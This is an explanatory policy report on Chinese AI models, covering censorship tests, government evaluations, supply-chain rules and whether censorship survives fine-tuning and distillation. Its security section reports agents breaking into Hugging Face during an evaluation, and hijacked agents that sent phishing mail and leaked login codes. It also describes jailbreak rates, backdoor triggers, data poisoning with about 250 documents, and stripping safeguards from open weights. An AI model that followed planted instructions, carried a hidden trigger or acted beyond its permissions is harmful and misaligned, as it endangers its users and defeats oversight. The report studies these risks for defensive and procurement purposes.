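| MiniMax M2 | China | 5 | 6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | France | 4 | 3 |
| DeepSeek Chat | China | 5 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3 Max | China | 0 | 0 |

To pass the benchmark, a model had to pass every question in both languages. All six Chinese models failed, which Ko emphasises, but so did nine of the eleven other models. The scores are more informative than the pass/fail results. Most of the Chinese models scored very badly, but MiniMax matched Grok and beat Mistral.

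Under the strict marking rules, an answer failed automatically if it contained certain phrases, such as "One China principle". An answer could therefore fail for naming Beijing's position, even if it explained that position accurately and then described Taiwan's elected government. To pass, an answer also had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty. The US government officially takes no position on this, so an answer that repeated American policy might fail too. Few people would expect a member of Taiwan's parliament, such as Ko, to be neutral on this subject, and a test written by an official in Beijing would have been just as partial. Ko marked the answers, a second reviewer checked the unclear ones, and Ko acknowledges that several independent markers would have been better.

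Ko also suggests that developers may have tuned three Chinese models to spread propaganda abroad, because the models scored worse in English than in Chinese. That is a strong claim to base on a few answers. For Kimi and an older Qwen model, the difference was one question. DeepSeek Chat passed four questions in Chinese that it failed in English, and there were no questions it passed only in English. If each of those four differences were equally likely to go either way, all four would favor the same language one time in eight. Ko reports a probability of 4.6 percent, but uses an approximation that is unreliable with so few cases.

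The choice of script may also have mattered, since Ko used only Traditional Chinese, and Huang and colleagues found much less propaganda from R1 in Traditional than in Simplified. Even so, R1 had its lowest rate in English, the opposite of what Ko found for DeepSeek Chat. Ko presents the propaganda explanation as speculative, and CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking make it less likely, because both models repeated more party talking points in Chinese than in English.

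Some of the larger studies have a related weakness in how they detect censorship. Pan and Xu identified refusals by looking for typical phrases in short answers, which works well for apologies but not for fluent, inaccurate answers. When Yang and colleagues tried a similar keyword method on their own data, it caught 73 percent of refusals but fewer than 5 percent of state-aligned answers. Pan and Xu partly made up for this by checking accuracy separately.

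### Models from other countries

Nearly all these tests cover subjects that China's government cares about, so they can show that Chinese models are more deferential to Beijing, but not whether American models are equally deferential to Washington.

Buyl and colleagues asked 19 models from eight countries to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, using up to six languages. The prompt did not mention opinions. In a new conversation, the same model then rated how positive each of its descriptions was. Asking for descriptions resembles ordinary use better than a political questionnaire does, but the score combines how a model writes about someone with how it judges its own writing.

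Some differences were predictable. American models asked in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models asked in Chinese were mostly more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Russian models were relatively favourable to people associated with anti-imperialism and nationalisation, and Western models to people associated with equality, peace and minority groups.

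Jais, from the United Arab Emirates, and Silma, from Saudi Arabia, stood out more than any Chinese or Russian model. Both were relatively negative about people associated with equality and minority groups. Neither country is a covered nation in the US defence statutes, so a rule that excluded models from covered nations to keep foreign values out of government software would miss the models that differed most from the rest. This assumes that two fairly small models, tested in late 2024, are a fair sample.

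The study assigns each model to the country of the organisation that released it, even if the base model came from elsewhere. Silma is built on Google's Gemma, and Vikhr, one of the three Russian models, is built on a model from Mistral, so classifying them by base model would make them American and French. The results for these two models suggest either that later training can change a model's slant or that much of the slant comes from the language of the question. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that language and region are hard to separate in their data, since a Russian model typically supports Russian and English while Claude supports all six languages.

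They also reject the idea of a neutral midpoint from which to measure bias. This is persuasive for contested values, because nobody can say how warmly a model ought to describe a socialist or a nationalist. But it doesn't apply to established facts such as Liu Xiaobo's nationality, which a buyer can reasonably require a model to get right without settling what neutrality means.

### The end of the official scores

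CAISI may have stopped publishing its narrative scores. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with China, complained in a letter to Lutnick on 13 August 2026 that CAISI no longer published results on propaganda and censorship in its latest evaluations of Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He based the complaint on press reports.

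In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told CAISI to study Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". That last phrase lets officials keep results private without necessarily breaching the plan. Khanna asked whether CAISI would continue testing models for propaganda and requested an answer by 1 September.

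The reported halt extended beyond reports on propaganda. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed a press account in June that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. CAISI and its British counterpart still released a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's hacking abilities in July. CAISI had also lost two directors since April. Khanna's letter does not establish whether officials suppressed the censorship results, gave them a lower priority or had nobody in charge to approve them.

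The centre's independence is also a problem. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported on 8 November that staff at the centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. This will make it easier for Chinese developers to dismiss the centre's scores as political if they return. Without those scores, American agencies will have to judge Kimi K3 by university studies of older models or run their own tests.

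## Does origin predict security risk?

Officials justify most origin rules on security grounds, but some of the risks they cite depend on origin much more than others. Data sent to a service in China is exposed to Chinese law regardless of which model the service uses. Safeguards vary so much between developers that a model's country of origin is a poor guide to how strong they are. Origin matters more for hidden flaws in the weights, because testing cannot rule them out and a buyer has to rely partly on trust in the developer. Published tests have not established that anyone planted such a flaw in a leading Chinese model.

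### Data on servers in China

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request their help. The duty applies "in accordance with law", and legal scholars disagree about how much it adds to powers the state already had. A Chinese company has little chance of contesting a demand in an independent court, and its customers would probably never learn of the demand.

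If an American official pastes a draft contract into DeepSeek's app, the text goes to servers in China. Encryption protects it from eavesdroppers on the way but not from DeepSeek, whose model has to process the text to answer. Moving the servers to Singapore would provide only limited protection, because Chinese authorities could still pressure the company's staff and owners in China.

The United States also compels companies to hand over data. Section 702 of its Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act covers the communications of foreigners abroad, and in 2020 the European Union's highest court struck down a transatlantic data agreement partly because of such powers. American companies differ in that they can challenge these demands in court, but a German hospital still has reason to consider whether either government could obtain its data.

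The risk to data depends on who holds it and where, so a hospital that runs Qwen on its own server doesn't have to send Alibaba anything. Model weights cannot open a network connection by themselves, but the software around them can. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) therefore advises companies to check where a model runs, what information leaves their systems and what executable code comes with the weights. It mentions a flaw in Transformers, a widely used library for running models, through which a malicious configuration file could run code on the user's machine. An attacker could exploit that flaw with a model from any country.

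Some of DeepSeek's troubles were ordinary security faults. VentureBeat lists a company database that researchers at Wiz found exposed in January 2025 and weaknesses that NowSecure found in the iPhone app. These faults are good reasons to avoid the service, but they are weak evidence that Chinese services are riskier in general. ChatGPT, an American service, had a bug in March 2023 that showed some users the titles of other people's conversations.

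### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models measured their vulnerability to jailbreaks and agent hijacking, which remains when the weights run outside DeepSeek's servers. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Jailbreaks mostly endanger third parties, because the user wants the harmful answer. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads while it works, such as an email. This endangers the agent's user.

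When CAISI used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions as agents built on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. TechRepublic reports that in one task, DeepSeek R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37 percent of tests, compared with 4 percent for the American models.

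Representative Darin LaHood hoped CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek would win support for banning it on government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*. The results are a good reason not to use the tested DeepSeek models as agents. But CAISI compared one Chinese developer with two American ones, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that is too few developers to separate the effect of the country from that of the company.

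### Country, effort or open release?

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford blames the jailbreak result on low spending on safety training. Hartford, who makes models that refuse very little, also complains that CAISI left out open-weight models such as Llama and calls OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b "hilariously easy to jailbreak".

A larger comparison supports him about Llama and contradicts him about gpt-oss. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), a study done at a research institute in Qatar, tested 121 models. Its jailbreak score combines results from three kinds of attack, and a higher score means the model resisted more attacks.

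| Model | Developer's country | Weights | Jailbreak resistance, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | China | Open | 99.5 |
| Claude 4.5 | United States | Closed | 98.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | United States | Open | 91.9 |
| GPT-5 | United States | Closed | 90.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | United States | Open | 73.6 |
| Phi-4 | United States | Open | 56.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | Open | 51.8 |
| GPT-4o | United States | Closed | 51.4 |
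| Llama 3.3 70B | United States | Open | 47.8 |

Neither country of origin nor open release predicts where a model falls on this list. DeepSeek-R1 scored about the same as GPT-4o, an American closed model from 2024, and slightly better than Llama. A buyer who assessed Qwen using CAISI's figures for DeepSeek would have badly misjudged it.

The scores have limits. Deniz and colleagues tested R1 through a programming interface, so filters around the model may have improved its score. Qwen3.5-27B also did worse than R1 when users made harmful requests directly, scoring 85.6 against 97.4 on a separate set of safety tests. The average gap between a model's best and worst jailbreak categories was 47 points, so a model that resists one style of jailbreak may fail badly against another.

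Deniz and colleagues conclude that post-training matters most for a model's safety, which supports Hartford's explanation. Results from *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) also fit it, because models from the same company differed widely. Jailbreaks succeeded 9.6 percent of the time against DeepSeek-V3.2 but 45.3 percent against its Speciale variant, and 18 percent against Kimi K2 but 0.7 percent against Kimi K2.5. They succeeded 30.5 percent of the time against Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

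CAISI later found that another Chinese model did much better than DeepSeek's. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that publicly known attacks never hijacked the model, although software-generated attacks tailored to it sometimes did. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even under the most effective public jailbreak. Its developer, Zhipu, is on the Entity List and DeepSeek is not, so a rule based on that list would have excluded the model that was harder to hijack.

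GLM-5.2 was weaker on biology, where it answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones. This could reflect a national difference in what developers work on, since much of China's safety standard concerns political content. But CAISI's safeguard tests compared American models that were all closed and ran with their developers' filters with Chinese models that were all open-weight and ran without added filters. This reflects how people use the models, but it means the tests cannot separate the effect of country from that of open release.

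Open release does affect the risk of deliberate misuse, because users can remove the refusals from both gpt-oss and GLM-5.2, no matter how well either model resists jailbreak prompts. Companies can also modify open models to make them safer. TechRepublic reports that Huawei and Zhejiang University retrained DeepSeek-R1, and Huawei says the new version blocks nearly all common threats.

### Kimi K3 and hacking

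In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before the company was due to release the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) or carry out simulated attacks.

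K3 was less capable than the best American models. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best closed models did so in six and seven. In a test on 41 flaws in browser software, K3 never gained full control of the target, whereas the leading models did so 20 times on average. The simulated network had no active defenders, so K3's one success shows only that it could attack a small, poorly protected system.

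To measure the American models' full ability, the testers turned off the outer safeguards that ordinary users encounter, so the results do not show that K3 had weaker safeguards than those models. The assessment does support concern about a capable model whose weights anyone can download.

An origin rule for government computers would not stop criminals from using a restricted model in attacks. The House Homeland Security Committee describes breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October 2026. According to the public accounts the committee relies on, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. South Korea had restricted DeepSeek on government computers more than a year earlier.

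The committee also warns that Zhipu's newest open-weight model can build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that its developer had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Someone could strip the Chinese model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. An equally capable American open-weight model would be just as useful to an attacker.

### Why testing cannot rule out a backdoor

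A backdoor is a behaviour that someone trains into a model so that it appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a coding model might write sound programs for everyone except one named company. Until the trigger appears, the model behaves normally and passes its tests.

Testers cannot try every possible trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 3 × 10²³ possibilities, and checking a billion every second would take about ten million years. Testers can guess likely triggers, such as the names of government departments, but the person who planted the backdoor can choose an unlikely one. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and other cryptographers proved that, under standard assumptions, some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test that relies only on a model's answers.

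Inspecting a model's weights helps only a little. They contain no readable instructions, and although researchers can trace some behaviours to particular parts of a model, they cannot list everything it might do. An open-weight model at least stays the same, so outsiders can study it for years, whereas the operator of a hosted service can replace the model overnight.

Hartford objects that CAISI's DeepSeek report contains no evidence of malicious behaviour or stolen data. That is a fair criticism of anyone who cites the report as proof of sabotage, but the lack of such findings is only weak evidence against sabotage, because tests like CAISI's would not detect a well-hidden backdoor. The House committee likewise warns of differences that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". The committee's report has a classified annex, so officials may have evidence that the public does not.

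### Insecure code and political subjects

The best-known public finding comes from CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike, an American security company, ran DeepSeek-R1's weights directly and gave the model 50 programming tasks. It varied only the description of the customer, using 121 versions that included hospitals, named American companies and organisations in Tibet. It ran every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests, and used another AI model to judge the security of the resulting code.

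R1's answers contained vulnerable code 19 percent of the time when the prompt described no customer, and 27.2 percent of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The increase of about eight percentage points is 43 percent of the original rate, which explains the headlines about code up to 50 percent less secure. References to Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code significantly worse. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45 percent of the time, sometimes after planning the whole program in its written reasoning.

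The Tibet figure is not strong evidence on its own. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, so the difference is roughly 20 vulnerable programs. If the answers were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3 percent of the time, so a few such gaps would be expected among 120 altered versions. The pattern is harder to dismiss, because the effects CrowdStrike highlights concern subjects that Beijing censors. The AI judge agreed with a human about whether code was vulnerable in 91 percent of a sample of 85 answers. Its mistakes would normally make a difference between prompts look smaller, unless the political words also influenced the judge.

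CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to sabotage these customers. It thinks it more likely that political training taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and that this association spread to unrelated work. Researchers have seen similar side effects in other models, which behaved badly elsewhere after being trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, and warns that models from other countries may have their own trigger words.

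If CrowdStrike is right, China's content rules can cause security faults that nobody intended. Origin would then matter, but mainly to customers whose work involves the subjects those rules cover. On ordinary programming tasks, Deniz and colleagues scored DeepSeek-R1 at 77.1 out of 100 for code security, above Claude 4.5 (70.3) and below GPT-5 (79.7).

A later result is relevant to more American customers. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder systematically wrote more vulnerable code for an American organisation than for a Chinese one. For a US defence contractor, the code was 19 percent more likely to be vulnerable. If that is a relative increase, a model that normally wrote 20 vulnerable programs in every hundred would write about 24. A contractor should take this seriously whatever the cause, but we cannot tell from the difference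 alone whether it results from sabotage or an accident of training.

### Who could plant a backdoor?

The Chinese government could order a Chinese developer to plant a backdoor and keep it secret. The developer would find it hard to refuse, although discovery could ruin its business abroad. Outsiders cannot reliably estimate how likely this is, but a defence ministry does not need a high probability to prefer another supplier. Hosting the model in the United States would not remove this risk, because the backdoor would be in the weights. A rule aimed at this risk therefore has to consider who trained the base model.

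Choosing an American model does not remove the risk of a backdoor, because an outsider can plant one by publishing text that the developer later collects for training. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents were enough to give models of several sizes a simple, harmless backdoor. With a Chinese model, there is the added possibility that the developer itself is working for a hostile state.

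A model can also behave dangerously without a backdoor. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) called the break-in the most important news of the week, even though Washington and Beijing were then arguing about whose models countries should use.

The harm a flawed model can do depends on what its user connects it to. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the firms in the House investigation used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. A backdoor in a model that only counts stock might produce a wrong order. The same backdoor in a coding agent that can change a company's software could give an attacker access to the systems of every customer who installs the next update.

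## Do censorship and values survive fine-tuning and distillation?

Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would ban the named Chinese developers' models and their derivatives. Banning derivatives makes sense as a measure against censorship only if they inherit the censorship. Copies do, and fine-tuned models sometimes do. In distillation, a student model can learn censorship from as few as ten censored answers, but experiments have found very little censorship in students that learned mainly technical subjects from a teacher with a different base model.

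### Copies

DeepSeek's R1 has censorship in its weights, so a copy of the model keeps it. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that the model either refused or answered with a stock statement favourable to China, after discarding prompts that any of three American models flagged as harmful.

Downloading a model does not include the filters its developer adds to the hosted service. When Naseh and colleagues ran Alibaba's QwQ-32B themselves, it clearly refused only 13 of 10,030 prompts, but Alibaba's web version was much stricter. An American company that hosts QwQ may therefore offer its English-speaking customers a much less censored product than Alibaba does.

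### Ordinary fine-tuning

Most companies that fine-tune a Chinese model want it to do something practical, such as write better Japanese or read invoices, rather than to change its politics. In *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) tested four Qwen models that Japanese companies had retrained for their home market. They asked each model 300 questions in Simplified Chinese, taken from a practice set for China's official safety tests, and compared the answers with those of 17 Chinese models and four of Meta's Llama models. They counted an answer as evasive if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot answer" or "As an AI language model".

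The Chinese models evaded 40.7 percent of the questions, the Japanese derivatives 11.7 percent and the Llama models 5.8 percent. But the four derivatives varied widely. Two never evaded a question, one evaded 11 percent and one evaded 35.7 percent. The most evasive derivative was therefore within the range of the nine original Qwen models in the study, which evaded between 29.7 and 67 percent.

Japanese training text alone does not explain the difference, because all four derivatives were trained on some. The version of Qwen each one started from might explain it. Alibaba publishes many Qwen models in two versions, one before post-training and one after, and Japanese developers have built on both. A derivative of the earlier version would never have had the refusals that Alibaba added in post-training. Ito and Takaguchi do not name the four models, so readers cannot check which version each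 one started from.

Their count is a rough measure of censorship. Some of the questions ask for help spreading false information, which many models would refuse regardless of the politics, and one Llama model evaded 21.3 percent. The count also misses fluent answers that repeat the Chinese government's position. When asked about Taiwan, one derivative called it "an inseparable part of China".

Some Qwen derivatives were registered as "domestic base models" in Japanese government projects. A Japanese agency that relied on that label could buy a model with much of Qwen's censorship intact.

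### Retraining to remove censorship

In February 2025, Perplexity, an American AI search company, released R1 1776, a retrained version of R1. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company identified about 300 censored subjects, collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, gathered factual answers, and used this material for further post-training. In an example from eWeek, a user asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price. The original R1 restated China's claim to the island, while R1 1776 discussed possible export bans, tariffs and cyberattacks.

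Perplexity's download page for R1 1776 describes a test on more than 1,000 examples, in which people and AI models judged whether answers were evasive. In an outside check, Naseh and colleagues put all 10,030 of their prompts to the model and found no refusals or stock official answers.

Perplexity's training seems to have made R1 1776 more willing to answer without making it better informed. Naseh and colleagues took 600 of the prompts and compared R1 1776's answers with those they had obtained from the original R1 by getting around its censorship. OpenAI's o3 judged the original more accurate in 62.5 percent of cases, and GPT-4.1 did so in 58 percent. Both judges are AI models that chose the better of two answers, so these percentages are not error rates. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

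The retraining also worked less well in Chinese. BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds* reports that R1 1776 refused many requests written in Chinese, even though Perplexity had used multilingual prompts. The tester, who goes by xlr8harder, suggested that this was a "generalization failure", because much of the Chinese text in training data is probably already censored and a correction learned in one language may not fully carry over to another.

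Compression may also restore some of the censorship that fine-tuning removed. In 2025, Can Rager and colleagues tried to draw out censorship from a smaller version of R1 1776, built on Llama, and failed when the model ran at full precision. After quantization, the same model gave refusals that matched the Communist Party's positions. A buyer should therefore test the exact file it plans to run.

Microsoft released MAI-DS-R1, its own retrained version of DeepSeek's R1, in April 2025. According to Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*, the training data included about 350,000 multilingual examples on subjects with reported biases and 110,000 examples about safety and when to refuse. R1 itself generated the reasoning and answers for both sets, according to the Azure catalogue page for *MAI-DS-R1*. Microsoft could use R1's own output to uncensor it because the model contains a good deal of information that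 it normally leaves out of its answers.

Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), who announced the model for Microsoft, report that it responded to 99.3 percent of prompts on blocked topics. That is about the same as R1 1776 and 2.2 times the rate of the original R1, which implies that the original responded to about 45 percent. These figures come from the model's developer, and a response rate does not measure accuracy.

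Refusals seem easier to remove than the rest of a model's political training, partly because they are easier to find. A developer can collect questions that a model declines to answer and train it on better answers, but it is much harder to list every subject on which the model leaves something out or quietly favours the official account. The response rates for R1 1776 and MAI-DS-R1 do not show whether retraining would remove side effects such as the insecure code that CrowdStrike found R1 writing for Tibetan customers.

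Results from DeepSeek's own models support the idea that much of the censorship comes late in training. Naseh and colleagues selected prompts that R1 censored, then tested them on V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training. V3 censored 13.4 percent of them. Because the prompts were selected this way, the true gap between the two models is smaller than this result suggests.

### CTGT's distillation experiment

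When a student model and its teacher have different base models, the student can pick up the teacher's censorship only through the training material. CTGT, a San Francisco company that studies the inner workings of AI models, tested this in July 2026 with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the teacher. In one example from *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026), both models were asked about detention camps for Uyghurs. The DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence that they existed, while the student described "internment-type facilities".

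The main student model was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and the subject was financial reasoning, such as pricing options. Much of the technical detail comes from *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, a post by CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla (cgorlla), and from *AI Model Distillation Safety*, an account of the experiment by the security vendor Penligent.

The student learned from DeepSeek's hints rather than by copying its answers. It first attempted a finance problem, and if it went wrong, the researchers located its first mistake. DeepSeek wrote a short hint for that point, the student continued from there in its own words, and training reinforced roughly the next 100 tokens. For comparison, CTGT trained a second copy of gpt-oss in the same way, except that gpt-oss wrote the hints. None of the training material concerned subjects sensitive in China.

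CTGT then tested the models on 152 pairs of prompts. Each pair matched a Chinese subject with a similar foreign one, such as the Great Leap Forward famine with the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Comparing the answers separates censorship about China from a general reluctance to discuss atrocities. Four AI judges, from xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, scored how fully each answer covered the facts. Their scores had a correlation of 0.948 with 96 human scores.

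The table gives Penligent's figures for avoidance, which is 100 minus the average score for covering the facts. A large gap means a model avoids Chinese subjects in particular.

| Model | Avoidance on Chinese subjects | Avoidance on matched subjects | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, the teacher | 71.21 | 25.76 | +45.45 |
| gpt-oss-120B before training | 15.75 | 15.32 | +0.43 |
| gpt-oss-120B with its own hints | 15.45 | 15.24 | +0.26 |
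| gpt-oss-120B with DeepSeek's hints | 14.08 | 15.49 | −1.39 |

DeepSeek's student had no more trouble with Chinese subjects than the original gpt-oss. Gorlla says every student stayed within one point of its base model, but in Penligent's figures DeepSeek's student differed by 1.8 points. This discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion, because the student moved away from its teacher's behaviour.

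CTGT's student began as an American model without DeepSeek's censorship and did not acquire it. CTGT therefore did not undo any censorship, despite the headline on Albergotti's article that censorship can be undone. The result is useful to a bank that wants DeepSeek's help with training its own finance model, but it does not help a company that has fine-tuned DeepSeek's weights determine whether the censorship is gone.

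Several people who replied to Gorlla's post called the result obvious, because finance training contains no politics. Gorlla had expected it too, but wanted data on a kind of training that companies use. The test was also easy for the student to pass, because CTGT's short hints gave the teacher far less influence than it would have if a developer trained the student on millions of complete answers from DeepSeek.

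CTGT's work covers only one teacher model and one kind of training, and it did not investigate what happened inside the models. The company also has a commercial interest, because it sells distilled models to financial firms and other regulated businesses, which worry about inherited censorship. But the models it sells do not use Chinese ones, and CTGT has published its prompts, scoring rules and code for others to check.

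### When the lessons include censored answers

DeepSeek itself carried out a much larger distillation. It trained six smaller models, four based on Qwen models and two on Llama models, on about 800,000 examples from R1. Naseh and colleagues gave all six the 10,030 prompts that R1 censored. The smaller models each censored between 0.15 and 0.30 percent, or roughly 15 to 30 prompts, mostly about the Tiananmen Square massacre. They therefore inherited little of R1's censorship, if any. The tests were in English and counted only refusals and stock answers, so they could have missed a milder slant or censorship in Chinese.

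The researchers next took 1,000 ordinary distillation examples, deliberately added a few censored answers in which R1 gave the official line on Taiwan, and trained a small Qwen model on the result. They then asked the model 200 other questions about Taiwan.

The model censored 82 percent of its answers with ten added examples and 95.5 percent with 30. With ten plain refusals, it censored 98.5 percent. The censorship also spread to political subjects that the added examples did not cover. The model's scores in mathematics and science stayed roughly the same, so a developer that checked only those scores would not have noticed the censorship.

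The student was a Chinese model, and an American one might need more than ten examples. Still, the result is evidence against measuring section 1651's "material part" by the share of training text. Ten examples, about 1 percent of this training set, determined how the model answered questions about Taiwan, while CTGT's student learned from DeepSeek's hints throughout its training and inherited nothing measurable.

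Developers can reduce this risk by removing political answers before training. This is simple for a set of coding lessons, but for a general assistant, the developer would have to find every answer that touches on a censored subject, including fluent answers that contain no refusal.

### Subliminal learning

Removing those answers may not always be enough, because a student model can sometimes acquire a teacher's trait from seemingly unrelated material. Researchers call this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. In one case, they told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained only on those numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats too.

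The effect depends strongly on whether the teacher and student have the same base model or closely related ones. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason for this. Suppose the student still has the base model's weights, and the teacher's weights differ from them by a small amount, Δ. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of how much each output changes when each weight changes. A small training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The part of that change in the direction of Δ is proportional to the squared length of JΔ, which cannot be negative, so the step does not move the student's weights away from the teacher's.

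Learning to imitate the teacher on any subject, even number sequences, therefore moves the student towards the teacher or leaves it where it was. If the student has a different base model, the same change to its weights has a different effect, and the argument no longer holds.

The mathematics gives the direction of the effect but not its size. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (Konig, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier work had not measured the size systematically. The effect may also depend on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Penligent describes 2026 research in which the effect disappeared when researchers trained all the weights. That would be only partly reassuring,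 because many companies use LoRA to save money.

### What this predicts for an American student

If an American developer starts from its own base model and distills only technical material from a Chinese model, the resulting model should inherit little or no censorship. CTGT's result fits this prediction, as do the very low censorship rates in DeepSeek's two distilled Llama models.

Gorlla plans to test a Chinese teacher with a Chinese student such as Qwen next, and considers transfer most likely there. But the theory predicts little subliminal transfer between DeepSeek and Qwen, because different companies trained them separately and they don't share a base model. Any censorship in a Qwen student could also have come from Qwen itself, so the experiment would need a comparison with a Qwen model that wasn't trained on the teacher's outputs.

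An American base model could still be at risk of subliminal transfer if the teacher was built on the same base model. For example, DeepSeek trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on R1's answers. If an American company used that model to teach another copy of the same Llama, subliminal transfer would be plausible, though the teacher has so little measured censorship in English that there may be little to pass on.

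In most other cases where the two models share a Chinese base, the student already contains Chinese weights and would count as a derivative even without distillation. Subliminal learning therefore adds little to the case for restricting American models that were only distilled from Chinese ones. The better argument for restricting them is that their developers may have trained them on censored answers.

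### Merged models

Merging is the least studied of the alterations. Averaging weights usually produces a working model only if the parent models share a base, so a merge that includes one Qwen model will often consist entirely of Qwen derivatives. Averaging would then preserve whatever they all inherited from Qwen and weaken any change made to only one of them, such as training against censorship. This is an inference from how merging works, and confirming it for a particular model requires testing the merged model itself.

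| Alteration | How much censorship the new model probably inherits | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | All that is in the weights, but none of the filters around a hosted service | Strong: direct tests of downloaded models |
| Quantized copy | Nearly all of it; refusals that retraining had suppressed may return | Limited, but the weights change little |
| Fine-tuning for another purpose | From almost none to as much as some originals have | Four Japanese models, tested in Chinese |
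| Retraining against censorship | Few refusals in English, more in Chinese; some slant may remain | Good for refusals, weak for accuracy and slant |
| Merging | Probably a good deal if all the parents share a Chinese base | Inference only |
| Distillation that includes censored answers | Potentially a great deal, even from a few examples | One experiment, with a Chinese student |
| Distillation on unrelated subjects, different base | Little or none | CTGT's experiment, supported by DeepSeek's own students |
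| Distillation on unrelated subjects, same base | Possibly some, depending on the training method | Experiments with other traits, not Chinese censorship |

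## Can tests show which model another was built from?

A buyer who wants to avoid inherited censorship needs to know which models a model was built from. Testers who have the weights of two models can nearly always tell whether they share an origin, even after hundreds of billions of tokens of further training. They make more mistakes when they have only the models' answers. Distillation is even harder to detect, because the student model doesn't have to contain any of the teacher's weights, and the available tests need a suspected teacher to compare it with.

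### What the developer declares

The easiest evidence to get is the developer's own statement on the model's download page, or model card, but the card may leave out the base model (Wu, Zhao and Chen, *TokenPrint*, 2026). Some licences require disclosure. Meta, for example, requires companies that use Llama 3 in a product to acknowledge that it is "Built with Meta Llama 3" (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, 2025). DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which requires only that copies keep the copyright notice. A company that runs R1 on its own servers and sells access distributes no copies, so the licence doesn't require it to tell customers that they are using R1.

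Section 1652 of the Senate's defence bill would require defence contractors to disclose what their AI systems contain. Under the text on Bill Sponsor, the Defense Department could not sign, renew or extend a contract involving AI until the contractor had submitted an "artificial intelligence functional bill of materials", a machine-readable inventory of the system's software, data and hardware. It would list each model's supplier, version, licence, origin, lineage and "integrity reference", and each dataset's creator, supplier and country of origin. The contractor would have to be able to deliver an updated inventory within 48 hours of a request.

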